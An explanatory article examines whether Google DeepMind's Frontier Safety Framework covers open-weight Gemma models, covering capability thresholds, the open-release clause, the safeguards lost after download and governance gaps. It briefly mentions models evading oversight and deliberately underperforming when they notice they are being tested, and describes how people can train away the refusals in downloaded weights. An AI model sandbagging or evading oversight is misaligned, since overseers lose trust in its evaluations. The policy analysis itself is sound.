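# How Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework Treats Gemma Open-Weight Models

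## What are Gemma and the Frontier Safety Framework?

Gemma is a family of AI models from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Anyone can download a Gemma model for free and run it on their own computer. The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's procedure for testing its most capable models for severe dangers, such as help with building a biological weapon, and deciding whether they are safe enough to release. Google's Gemini models run on Google's servers, where the company can watch for misuse and step in. It cannot do this when Gemma runs on someone else's computer, so it is unclear how much the framework can achieve for models of this kind.

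### Open weights

A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the developer's software adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and the finished set holds nearly everything the model has learned. To run the model, a computer turns a prompt into numbers and does many calculations on them using the weights. A person who has the weights file and some free software needs nothing more from the developer to do this.

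Users of a hosted model such as Gemini never touch the weights. They send a prompt to Google's servers and get a reply back. Google can pass both through a filter, keep a log, close the account of someone who keeps asking about nerve agents, and change or withdraw the model overnight. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for download, so that other people can run and alter it without the developer. (The term is narrower than "open source". Google publishes Gemma's weights, but not the data it trained them on.)

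A person who has the weights can run the model offline, where nobody at Google sees the prompts. According to Verdict's *Google unveils Gemma 4 open AI models for diverse hardware use*, the smaller models of the current generation, Gemma 4, run without a connection on Android phones and on the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

The holder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. Google's *Introducing MedGemma 2* describes how the organisation Jacaranda Health did this in Tanzania with MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, to bring a text-message service for mothers to speakers of local languages. Further training can also change a model much more. Google DeepMind gave one of the small Gemma 4 models a vocabulary of nearly 20,000 human genes and trained it on more than 564 million cell states, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Introduces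 CellGemma, A Specialised Open AI Model For Predicting Cellular Responses* (2026). The resulting model predicts how human cells react to drugs. Outsiders with the data and computing power can attempt similar projects, so an open-weight model can gain abilities after its release that it did not have at the time.

Filters are even easier to bypass. Anyone who has the weights can leave out a separate program that checks prompts and replies, and can use fine-tuning to undo refusals the developer trained into the model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also warns that releasing weights "may enable the removal of any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model".

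Finally, the holder can keep the model for good, which makes a release of weights irreversible. Google can take down a download page, but it cannot delete the copies people already have or force a corrected version on them. If someone finds a dangerous capability after launch, the developer can switch off a hosted model, but with an open-weight model it can only stop distributing new copies, and other people may continue to share theirs.

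### The Gemma family

Google introduced the first Gemma models in February 2024 to compete with other open model families such as Meta's Llama, according to DigiBangla Tech's *Gemma Gains Ground*. Four more generations have followed, if one counts Gemma 3n, a line of small models for phones and similar devices.

| Generation | Release | Largest model (parameters) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | February 2024 | 7 billion | Google's own Gemma licence |
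| Gemma 2 | 2024 | 27 billion | Google's own Gemma licence |
| Gemma 3 | 2025 | 27 billion | Google's own Gemma licence |
| Gemma 3n | 2025 | E4B (about 4 billion "effective") | Google's own Gemma licence |
| Gemma 4 | 2 April 2026 | 31 billion | Apache 2.0 |

The "effective" count leaves out a block of embedding parameters, so Gemma 4's E4B model has 8 billion parameters in total and 4.5 billion effective ones. Google replaced its own licence terms with a standard and very permissive open-source licence, a change that Mynet's *Google, yeni Gemma 4 modellerini duyurdu* also notes.

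Gemma 4 was released in four sizes. A fifth, with 12 billion parameters, followed on 3 June 2026, and *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presented it as a model for laptops. These models need only modest hardware. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists the weights of the 31-billion-parameter model at 64 gigabytes in their original form and 19.2 gigabytes after quantisation, which compresses a model by storing each weight with less precision. The compressed version fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, with some loss of quality. Quantisation reduces the smallest model to 0.8 gigabytes.

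Google describes Gemma 4 as "built from the same world-class research and technology as Gemini 3". The two families share, for example, a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the pieces a model processes. The phrase refers to the methods behind the models, and people who download Gemma do not get Gemini's weights. The Gemma Team at Google DeepMind trained the 12-billion-parameter model from scratch, using a new design that handles images and sound without separate encoders.

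No Gemma 5 had appeared by early December 2026. Google DeepMind's page for the Gemma family listed nothing later than Gemma 4 in mid-November. CellGemma, which the company announced on 1 December, builds on Gemma 4, as does MedGemma 2.

*Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) announced on 20 August 2026 that the Gemma family had passed one billion downloads and that developers had published more than 100,000 variants. Downloads had stood at 150 million in May 2025 (Tech Economy, *Google’s Gemma Hits 150 Million Downloads, But Licensing Limits Commercial Use*, 2025). TNW's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads* points out that the billion is Google's own count, and that the company has not published its method or split the total by model. The count leaves out the copies of Gemma inside Android and Chrome, which would raise it. It may also include many downloads by the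 same person or server, so it does not measure the number of users. Gemma is not the most downloaded open family, since Alibaba had claimed three billion downloads for its Qwen models five days earlier. Still, even a small fraction of Google's number would make it impossible to recall the models.

### How the framework works

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of the framework in May 2024, 2.0 in February 2025, 3.0 in September 2025 and 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Version 3.1 was still the newest in late September 2026, when Rijo (2026) described its changes in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. The framework applies to "frontier" models, broadly Google's most powerful, and whether Gemma counts as one depends on the exact wording.

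The Frontier Safety Framework starts from four risk domains. Three concern misuse by people: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation, which means using a highly persuasive model to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. The fourth combines machine learning research with misalignment, and covers models that accelerate AI development beyond what society can manage, or that act against their operators' intentions and evade their oversight.

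Within each domain, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimal set of abilities it would need to do so. That set defines a critical capability level (CCL), a point at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. There are five CCLs.

For example, a model reaches the weapons threshold, CBRN uplift level 1, if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift, in a set of reference scenarios, to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Uplift means extra help compared with a world without generative AI, so a model can reach the threshold even if a rival's model is just as helpful. The choice of actor matters because a state weapons programme has its own experts and would gain less from a chatbot than a small group with some money and patchy training. The framework gives no figure for "severe",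 in deaths or dollars, and Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

Version 3.1 added a lower tier, the tracked capability level (TCL), for harm that is significant but not severe. One of the two TCLs, for CBRN, concerns a material risk of smaller attacks by the same low to medium resourced actors. A model reaches the other, for stealth and situational awareness, when Google can no longer rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards.

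Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL, because it assesses models at intervals and capabilities may grow past a CCL between assessments. When a model crosses the alert threshold for CBRN uplift, Google examines how close the model is to the CCL, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. The plan will usually consist of mitigations. But if Google finds that the model is still far from the CCL and its risks remain acceptable, the plan may instead include moving the alert threshold.

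Google carries out a critical capability assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. The assessment centres on "early warning evaluations", which test for the dangerous abilities needed to carry out the threat scenarios. Evaluators try to give the model the tools and computing time that a determined attacker would give it, since the model alone may look weaker than a system someone later builds around it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers the company's newest frontier model, divides its CBRN part into sections on threat modelling, the CCL, the TCL, external testing, and the possibility that the model noticed the test and deliberately underperformed.

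Later versions of a model first get a lighter check, called the material capability change assessment. Google uses characteristics such as the version's size and its scores on general benchmarks to decide whether it needs the full assessment. Google says it "may" also run the lighter check on models that are not at the frontier.

The framework sets out two kinds of mitigation for models that reach a threshold. Security mitigations protect the weights against theft and tampering. For CBRN uplift level 1, Google recommends Security Level 2+, which combines the second of the security levels that the research organisation RAND drew up for model weights with added defences against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google reasons that a leak could be highly damaging, because defences against some CBRN threats are hard to build, but that the people who would gain most from such a model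 are unlikely to be skilled at stealing weights.

Deployment mitigations counter misuse of a deployed model. Google's examples are safety post-training (teaching the model to refuse), monitoring, account moderation, detecting and patching jailbreaks (prompts that bypass the refusals), user verification and bug bounties. Google tests how robust its chosen mitigations are and estimates the remaining risk. For a model at a CCL, it must also write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

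Google then decides whether to accept the risk. A model that has reached no threshold passes. A model at CBRN uplift level 1 must meet two conditions. First, before any external release, the deployment mitigations must have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level, as judged by what the framework calls "the appropriate governance function". At this stage Google may consider other companies' models, although they play no part in the definition of the threshold. If an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is already public, the marginal risk, meaning the risk added by one more release, is probably low. Second, the weights must be adequately secured, though under an open-release clause Google may set aside the recommended security level if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

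### Safeguards that need a host

All of this can work together when Google hosts the model. The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported that at the end of September 2026 Google gave Gemini 4 Argon only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts and planned to widen access after hearing from them. The safeguards in the model's safety report include interventions while the model is running, monitoring after launch, enforcement against accounts and a programme of trusted access. All of these require users to reach the model through Google.

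Most of Google's examples of deployment mitigations require Google to keep control of the model. When someone downloads a model, Google has no account to suspend and no user to verify. Google can pay a researcher who finds a jailbreak and train a more resistant version, but anyone who prefers the old version can keep using it. In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, the Gemma Team commits to "monitoring downstream model usage", but for a copy on an offline laptop, it can do little more than read what people choose to publish about it. Safety post-training remains in the downloaded weights, but anyone who has them can remove it with further training.

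## Does the framework apply to Gemma?

Google wrote the framework for its frontier models, and the current definition excludes a Gemma model that is well behind Gemini. Google may choose to assess such a model but has not committed to doing so. The Gemma Team still states in its reports that its safety testing upholds the framework's commitments. That can be true even if Google never fully assessed Gemma, because it may never have committed to a full assessment.

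The framework can apply to a model even if Google publishes its weights. In version 3.1, Google uses the term "external deployment" for any release to people or organisations outside the company, which includes downloadable weights as well as chatbots. The open-release clause would also be pointless if the framework excluded all open-weight models. Whether the framework applies depends on how capable the model is, and each version gives a different description of the models Google will test.

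### The wording of the four versions

Versions 1.0 and 3.1 of the framework do not mention Gemma, and neither do the passages in versions 2.0 and 3.0 where Google sets out which models it will assess. Whether the framework applies to a given Gemma model therefore depends on general wording and on which version was in force when that model came out.

| Version | Published | Models Google tests | Gemma releases while it was current |
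|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | "Frontier models", periodically | Gemma 2 |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | "Our most powerful frontier models", regularly | Gemma 3, Gemma 3n |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | A new frontier model, for its first external deployment | Gemma 4, first four sizes |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | The same, but with a definition of "frontier" | Gemma 4 12B |

Google released the first Gemma models before the framework existed. It released Gemma 2 before the framework was due to be in effect, as version 1.0 set a target of implementing it by early 2025.

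Version 1.0 does not define a frontier model, but it is the most specific version about timing. Google aimed to evaluate "our models" each time their effective compute grew sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute combines model size, training data, computing power and improvements in algorithms into one measure. Google roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. It planned to make its tests sensitive enough to flag a model at least one evaluation interval before it reached a CCL.

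This schedule suits a series of ever larger models. A small model with less effective compute than one Google has already tested would not trigger a new round of testing, and this probably applies to most Gemma models.

An outsider can at least estimate one side of the comparison. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of a word. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the Gemma Team trained the 27-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens, so the total is

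6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (14 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The same sum for the 12-billion-parameter model, trained on 12 trillion tokens, gives about 0.9 × 10²⁴. Both figures leave out the computing used for the "teacher", a larger model whose predictions Gemma 3 learned to imitate. They also don't account for better algorithms, so they are not estimates of effective compute. Applying the sixfold rule would also require the corresponding figure for the last Gemini model Google tested, which Google did not promise to publish. Even the rough sum is impossible for Gemma 4, because the Gemma Team gives no token count.

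Google had replaced the sixfold interval by the time Gemma 3 came out in March 2025. In version 2.0, Google wrote that it intended to evaluate "our most powerful frontier models regularly". This is narrower than the wording of 1.0, since a company with several frontier models could test only the most powerful ones. Google also intended to evaluate "any of these models" that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities. "These models" seems to mean the most powerful ones, so a large increase in capabilities within the Gemma family would not by itself have made a Gemma model subject to evaluation.

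Version 3.0 states that Google conducts a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model, whereas version 2.0 stated only an intention to do so. Version 3.0 also commits Google to reassessing the model when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, until Google retires the model or deploys a more capable one.

But Google did not explain the word "frontier" where it made this commitment, and version 3.0 has no glossary. That version was in force when the first four sizes of Gemma 4 came out on 2 April 2026. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* calls Gemma a family of "lightweight open models" and distinguishes it from "Gemini frontier models", which suggests that Google saw only Gemini as covered. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* credits Gemma 4 with "frontier-level performance on highly complex reasoning tasks". That was presumably praise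 for the model's scores, not a reference to the framework, but a reader who had only version 3.0 could have argued either that Gemma was covered or that it was not.

Google also changed the framework's wording on fine-tuning, which matters for open weights. In a footnote to version 1.0, Google said a model's capabilities include anything that "reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding" could add. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools or lets it work through a long task. People who download Gemma are sure to fine-tune it, so the footnote would have required testers to consider what capabilities those people could add. In version 3.1, Google still lists scaffolding and "other augmentations" but no longer names fine-tuning in that passage.

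### Who is at the frontier?

Google published version 3.1 of the framework, with a glossary, fifteen days after it released Gemma 4 in April. Google defines a frontier model as one that has learned from a large data set, displays significant generality, can perform a wide range of distinctive tasks and has "high-impact capabilities". Its general capabilities must also "near or exceed those of other Google models". Google specifies that these are agentic and reasoning-based capabilities, roughly the ability to carry out tasks independently and to think through hard problems.

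Gemma 4 clearly meets the conditions about data, generality and range of tasks. Google does not explain what makes a capability "high-impact", so whether the framework applies depends mostly on how Gemma 4 compares with other Google models.

It is more sensible to take "other Google models" to mean the company's most capable ones, which in practice means the latest Gemini models. Read literally, the comparison with "other Google models" would exclude almost nothing, because nearly every new model a company releases is better than something it released before. For example, the largest Gemma 4 model solved 89.2% of the problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, against 20.8% for Gemma 3 27B. On the literal reading, Google would have had little reason to write the separate provision for models "not on the frontier".

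A Gemma model well behind Gemini then falls outside the definition. Google does not say how close counts as "near" and names no benchmark or margin, so it can decide borderline cases as it sees fit.

Under this definition, the threshold for a frontier model also rises as Gemini improves. The Gemma Team reported that Gemma 3 27B was comparable to Gemini 1.5 Pro across benchmarks, but Google already had Gemini 2.0 by then. If this pattern continues, each Gemma generation can match what was recently Google's best model and still not count as a frontier model.

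Unlike frontier status, a CCL does not depend on how a model compares with Google's other models. A future Gemma model could therefore reach a CCL without being a frontier model, if Gemini had passed the same level a generation or two earlier. Google would by then know a good deal about the danger from testing Gemini, but version 3.1 would not require it to run the full assessment on the Gemma model before publishing the weights.

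The framework might cover Gemma in one other way, if Gemma counts as a version of Gemini. Google treats checkpoints and versions as the same model if their base capabilities come primarily from the same foundational training run. The Gemma Team trains its models by distillation. For each token, Gemma 3 learned to match the probabilities that a larger teacher model assigned to a sample of 256 possible next tokens. Much of a Gemma model's ability thus comes from another model. But the student is a separate network with its own training run, so calling it a version of its teacher would stretch Google's definition.

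### The route for other models

For a model that is not at the frontier, everything depends on the word "may" in version 3.1, where Google leaves itself free to run the lighter check, the material capability change assessment, on such models. Version 3.0 has no such provision in its account of risk assessment. A Gemma model would go through these steps:

1. **Google decides whether to look at the model.** This is optional. Google names no benchmark score that would oblige it to start, and a plan to publish the weights does not oblige it either.
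2. **Google carries out the lighter check.** Besides size and benchmark scores, it considers where the model came from and what kinds of input it handles. For an updated Gemini model, Google looks for changes since the last checkpoint that had a full assessment. It does not say what it would compare a Gemma model with, and an earlier Gemma would give a very different picture from the current Gemini.
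3. **Google may add some tests for dangerous capabilities.** These are shortened versions of the early warning evaluations, including automated benchmarks, and their purpose is to confirm that the model remains below the thresholds. Google describes them for updated versions of frontier models, where they are optional too.
4. **Google decides whether the model needs a full assessment.** An updated frontier model needs one if it has become materially more capable and Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google gives no separate test for other models, so it would presumably use something similar.
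5. **Google carries out the critical capability assessment.** Google describes step 4 as deciding whether this assessment is "required", so it would be hard to justify stopping there if the answer were yes.

Google therefore has the most discretion at the start, because a full assessment could become a requirement only if Google takes the optional first step.

Google also does not promise to publish the results of these steps. The framework's disclosure section covers a model that has reached a CCL and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". In that case Google aims to share relevant information with government authorities and may consider telling other outside organisations. If Google checks a Gemma model and finds nothing alarming, it need not tell anyone. The public therefore cannot distinguish a model that passed the check from one that Google never checked,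 unless Google volunteers the information.

There is a reasonable case for leaving Google this discretion. Full assessments take expert time, and Google releases many small models. It would waste that time to test whether a model with 2.3 billion effective parameters can replace a team of AI researchers when a far stronger Gemini model cannot. Google also writes that its approaches and mitigations are not limited to models it believes could pose a severe risk, so it can apply them more widely than the definition requires.

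The case is weaker for open weights, since Google cannot recall a model that it should have tested. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* makes the same point, saying that "the irreversible nature of weight releases requires rigorous risk assessment". Version 3.1 contains no rule to that effect, and small models have the same optional route whether they are hosted or open-weight.

### What the Gemma reports say about the framework

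The Gemma Team has twice written, in nearly the same words, that it upholds the framework. The fuller statement is in the report on Gemma 3, which came out while version 2.0 was in force. The team said it had evaluated earlier Gemma models for capabilities relevant to extreme risks. For Gemma 3 it chose a "streamlined set of evaluations" and reserved in-depth assessments of dangerous capabilities for models that might present a heightened risk. It reasoned that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model often gives enough assurance about less capable ones. The team did test Gemma 3's knowledge of CBRN topics, because the model had become better at science. It wrote that it balances development speed with targeted testing "while upholding the commitments laid out in our Frontier Safety Framework".

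This explains fairly clearly how Google could comply without fully assessing Gemma. In version 2.0, Google said only that it intended to evaluate its most powerful frontier models. If it evaluated Gemini, it did what it said it would, and the CBRN test on Gemma 3 was extra.

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* repeats the sentence about speed, targeted testing and the framework, but drops the rule of thumb and the explanation of when the team would carry out an in-depth assessment. Instead, it states that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models".

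Taken at face value, this is a much stronger claim, because Gemini models are tested for the CCLs and the "same" evaluations should include those tests. But the tests described in the report measure how often the models break Google's content policies on subjects such as child sexual abuse material, hate speech, harassment and instructions for dangerous activities. The team reports "minimal policy violations" and major improvements over earlier Gemma models, but gives no result for any CCL.

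Google has published such results for Gemini. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google ran its full suite of evaluations on Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model was markedly better than Gemini 2.0 Pro. For CBRN, experts assessed the model's answers to open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. The team also gave the model multiple-choice benchmarks, shuffled the answers over 100 runs and reported the average score. It concluded that the model had not reached CBRN uplift level 1 as Google then defined it, although it might lower some barriers for people with few resources. Outside testers also examined the model. Readers can see what the threshold was and whether Google judged that the model had reached it, even if they doubt that judgement.

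Google has published no similar results for Gemma 4, but it may still have run the tests, since neither a full assessment nor a light one has to end in a public report. Outsiders can rely only on the Gemma Team's statements, which are consistent with two possibilities. Google may have assessed Gemma 4 against every CCL and found it safely below them. Or it may have decided that Gemma 4 was not a frontier model, run content-safety tests and concluded that it had kept its commitments because none applied.

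The second history seems more likely. It matches the policy the Gemma Team described for Gemma 3, and "targeted" is an odd word for a full assessment. The claim that Gemma 4 went through the same evaluations as Gemini may refer only to content-safety tests, which Gemini models also go through. Google could remove the doubt by saying whether Gemma 4 had a critical capability assessment.

It is also unclear which version of the commitments the team meant. The report cites Google DeepMind's 2024 announcement of the framework, which introduced version 1.0. But the report also contains a leaderboard dated 19 June 2026, so the team finished it at least two months after version 3.1 came out. The old citation may just be habit, since authors often cite a policy's first announcement even after the policy has changed. It isn't enough to show that Google tested Gemma 4 under outdated rules.

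The version does matter, because the report covers all five sizes of Gemma 4, and they were not all released under the same version. The four models released on 2 April came under version 3.0, which had no tracked capability levels. By the time the 12-billion-parameter model came out on 3 June, Google had added the tracked capability level for CBRN, which a small model is more likely to reach than a CCL. If Google gave the June model a full assessment, it had to consider a danger that had no separate threshold in April. The Gemma Team makes one statement about the framework for all five models and does not mention the change.

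### Does the law fill the gap?

EU law applies to Gemma, but the document Google has published under it does not cover dangerous capabilities. The EU requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data, and Google has done this for Gemma 4 using the official template. This suggests that Google accepts that Gemma 4 is legally a general-purpose model, whether or not it meets the company's own definition of a frontier model. *Gemma 4* (2026), a review of the summary by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, found that it differs only minimally from Google's summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family.

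The lab gave the summary a C for transparency, with a score of about 60%, and a C for usefulness. For example, where the template calls for a list of large public data sets, Google answered that its data came from sectors such as education, government, law and research. Better answers would give readers more information about what went into Gemma 4, but would still not show whether anyone had tested what the model could help people do.

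## What would the framework require if an open model reached a critical capability level?

Google could still publish the weights, but it could probably justify doing so only if another company had already made a similarly dangerous model public. The open-release clause lets Google set aside the recommended security measures if it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks, but this exception applies only to protecting the weights from theft and tampering. Google would also have to find that its safeguards against misuse had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and most of those safeguards stop working when people download the model.

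Google has not announced that any Gemma model has reached a critical capability level, but one may soon. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the safety documents for Google's newest frontier model, notes that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. Gemma 3 roughly matched a Gemini model of the previous generation, so a future Gemma might match Argon.

### How the clause came about

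Version 1.0 had no open-release clause. Google described five levels of security for model weights, from ordinary industry practice to hardened systems that generally keep the weights out of human reach, but had not yet decided which level each CCL needed. If a model reached the warning thresholds before suitable mitigations were ready, Google promised to pause deployment or development, or take other steps, so that no model at a CCL was released without appropriate safeguards. This promise had no exception for open weights. Google also wrote that deployment mitigations might apply to a model's "descendants", a word that later versions do not repeat. For Gemma, descendants would include the variants that outsiders train.

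Shortly before version 1.0 of the framework came out, Google (2024) told the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration that decisions about releasing AI models require weighing benefits against risks. It used Gemma as an example of free access to weights.

In February 2025, Google added the idea to version 2.0, which was also the first to recommend a security level for each CCL. Google wrote that it might adjust these levels if its understanding of the risks changed, for example if it judged that the benefits of an open release outweighed the risks. The example fits awkwardly, because a model's benefits give Google no new information about the model's risks.

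In version 3.0, Google kept the clause as a reason for adjusting security levels and also added it to the criteria for accepting a model's risk. Those criteria were introduced with "if, for example", which left room for other grounds for acceptance. In version 3.1, Google removed "for example", so the conditions now read as a complete list. It also extended the clause to the tracked capability levels.

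| Version | Recommended security for CBRN uplift | Where the clause appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | None assigned | Nowhere |
| 2.0 | Level 2 | Reasons for adjusting security levels |
| 3.0 | Level 2 | Also in the criteria for accepting risk |
| 3.1 | Level 2+ | The same places, and now also for TCLs |

Google also changed a neighbouring provision. Under version 2.0, it could relax security if a model was no more capable than widely available models that had not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks. Since version 3.0, the other models need only be public and have weaker security, so a rival's weaker security can justify relaxing Google's even if the rival's model has contributed to severe risks.

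### What the clause sets aside

Google recommends Security Level 2+ for all three misuse CCLs: CBRN uplift, cyber uplift and harmful manipulation. The measures may include background checks, an insider-threat team, exercises simulating well-resourced attackers, and staff on call around the clock. For a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, Google recommends level 3, which may add controls that prevent anyone from accessing the weights alone. For a model that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost, it recommends level 4, with further isolation of the weights and stronger protection of data centres. Google specifies no level for the two TCLs and requires only security that it considers adequate.

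These measures can protect Gemma's weights before release, but they serve no purpose once the weights are public. Without the exception in the clause, the recommended levels would rule out an open release at any CCL.

It does so at every threshold, including the one for automating AI research. Google warns that unrestricted access to such a model could be catastrophic if nobody has an effective defence against rapidly improving AI systems. It is hard to think of benefits that would justify publishing those weights, but Google has not ruled it out.

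The clause also conflicts with Google's reason for choosing level 2+ for CBRN uplift, which is that the people the model would help most are unlikely to be good at stealing weights. If Google publishes the weights, these people don't have to steal them. An open release would also make the model easier to get than most leaks would, so the benefits would have to be very large to outweigh the risks.

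### A Gemma model at the CBRN threshold

Suppose Google runs the full assessment on a future Gemma model, which it may not have to do if the model is not at the frontier, and finds that it has reached CBRN uplift level 1. Google still wants to publish the weights. Under version 3.1, it would have to:

1. **Develop safeguards and test them.** Google would use the results to write a residual risk assessment, an estimate of the risk that remains after mitigation.
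2. **Write a safety case arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable.** Version 2.0 required one only before a general public release, but since version 3.0 Google has required one for external deployments more broadly.
3. **Obtain internal approval.** Google's governance function must sign off before the release.
4. **Deal with the security recommendation.** Here Google could use the open-release clause.

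If the model had reached only the TCL for CBRN, Google would still need a residual risk assessment and internal approval, but no safety case.

The benefits of openness officially count only in step 4, so Google cannot use the clause about them to excuse poor safeguards against misuse, however useful the model is. Most of the difficulty is therefore in steps 1 and 2, where Google has to show that its safeguards work. There is some room for argument, though, because Google also says that mitigations should be proportionate to a model's risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation".

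| Safeguard in Google's list | What happens after download |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | It comes with the weights, but users can train it away |
| Monitoring | It stops, because Google cannot see prompts or replies |
| Account moderation | It stops, because users need no account |
| Jailbreak detection and patching | Google can correct new versions, but not existing copies |
| User verification | Google could check who downloads the model, but not who receives a copy from them |
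| Bug bounties | Researchers can still report flaws, but the fixes reach only new copies |

If an open model reached a critical capability level, Google would have to rely almost entirely on refusal training as a safeguard. As an example of good evidence, Google describes tests in which a model's refusal rate and resistance to jailbreaks suggest that attackers are unlikely to get around the safeguards. Such tests suit a hosted model, whose users can attack it only through prompts. People who have the weights can change the model itself, so Google would also have to fine-tune the model as an attacker would and see how long the refusals last.

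Google could also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. But if this worked well enough, the model might not reach CBRN uplift level 1.

### Would the remaining risk be acceptable?

Google lists several factors that a residual risk assessment could consider besides the strength of the safeguards, and most of them count against open weights.

Google considers how likely people are to misuse the model or disable its safeguards, and whether its capabilities could improve after the assessment. For an open model, Google would have to assess the strongest version that outsiders could plausibly build from the weights, which is harder than assessing the version it releases.

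Google notes that small, private deployments may carry much less risk than large public ones. An open release is about as large and public as a deployment can be, and Google cannot make it smaller later. By contrast, Google first released Gemini 4 Argon to a limited group of users. According to El Colombiano's *¿Miedo por la IA?*, Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that releasing frontier capabilities of this level safely calls for a gradual approach. Google could do something similar with Gemma by hosting the model for some months before publishing the weights. It would then learn how people try to misuse the model while it could still respond, but it would lose control of the model once it published the weights.

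Google expects to need stronger mitigations if people have often tried to misuse models at the same threshold. If such attempts are rare, weaker ones may be enough. Evidence is poor for open models because nobody logs what people do with them offline, so a lack of reported incidents may only mean that nobody was looking. If Gemma is among the first models to reach the threshold, there may also be no history of misuse to examine. Even a few years without incidents would be weak evidence of low risk, since severe attacks are rare but do enormous damage.

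**Other public models** are the only factor likely to favour release. Google approves a deployment if the increase in the likelihood of harm is acceptably small, so the result depends on what is already available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a severe attack is 1% when no model at this threshold is public, and that the first open-weight model to reach it raises the chance to 3%. A second, similar model might raise it only to 3.2%, since most people who wanted such help could already get it. Google could reasonably refuse to release the first model but release the second.

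The comparison is of limited help for an open-weight Gemma. Google's example involves another company's public model that has reached the same threshold with less effective safeguards. If the rival runs only on its maker's servers, with monitoring and account bans, an open-weight Gemma would have the weaker safeguards. The argument works best if the rival is also open-weight, but if users can remove the refusals from both models, Gemma's safeguards are no better than the rival's.

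The argument would also be harder to make for a Gemma model that reached one of the machine learning research CCLs. Google does not list other companies' models among the factors for those thresholds, although the list is not exhaustive.

For CBRN, the framework comes close to forbidding Google from being the first to publish the weights of a model that reaches the critical capability level, unless it finds safeguards that still work after the weights are downloaded. If a rival publishes such weights first, it becomes much easier for Google to do the same.

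### Problems with comparing models

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, criticise this reasoning in several companies' safety policies. They think comparing risk with a baseline is generally sensible, but using a competitor's model as the baseline can make everyone less safe.

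One objection is that a company rarely knows enough about its competitors. It may overestimate what a rival's model can do or miss safeguards that the rival keeps secret, and wrongly conclude that it can relax its own. This is less of a problem if the rival model is open-weight, because Google would not have to rely on the competitor's public statements. It could download the model, run the same CBRN tests on it as on Gemma, and try to remove the refusals from both. Google could still get the answer wrong, since dangerous capabilities are hard to measure even in a company's own models.

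Williams and colleagues also list three conditions that must hold if another dangerous model is to leave the risk of misuse unchanged. Each could fail for Gemma:

- **Would-be attackers know about the existing model.** Gemma is famous, and someone who has never heard of an obscure rival may well try Gemma.
- **They can switch to it easily.** Gemma models run on ordinary computers. If the rival needs a rack of expensive chips, a Gemma release could help people who could not have used the rival.
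- **The two models are no more useful together than apart.** One might be better at planning an attack and the other at solving laboratory problems, for example.

Even an accurate comparison can lead to bad results if every company makes one. In the invented example, each later release adds only 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack. Ten such releases would add two points, as much as the first model did, though no company would have approved an increase that large. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also warn of a "race to the bottom", in which the least careful company sets the standard for the others.

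### Who would decide?

It is unclear who at Google would make the judgement, because the open-release clause identifies the judge of benefits and risks only as "we". Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might review Google's response when a model reached an alert threshold. Version 3.1 refers only to legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures", and to the unnamed governance function that approves deployments.

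*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a generally favourable review by a member of GovAI, points out that Google does not say who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. It also criticises the lack of firm commitments on when Google will involve outside experts and what information it will give them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies, gives Google DeepMind a C for its safety framework. The institute recommends that Google appoint an executive risk officer and commission independent audits, and says it remains unclear which internal body could stop a deployment without the company leaders' agreement.

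Google has also moved some of the people who would assess the risk. iXBT's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), citing Quartz, reported that 90 specialists were to leave Google DeepMind in September for the division responsible for government relations, lobbying and public policy. Their work includes testing models for CBRN risks. Several of them worried that the move could limit their independence and their access to developers. Helen King, who leads the team, said its work, staffing and access would not change.

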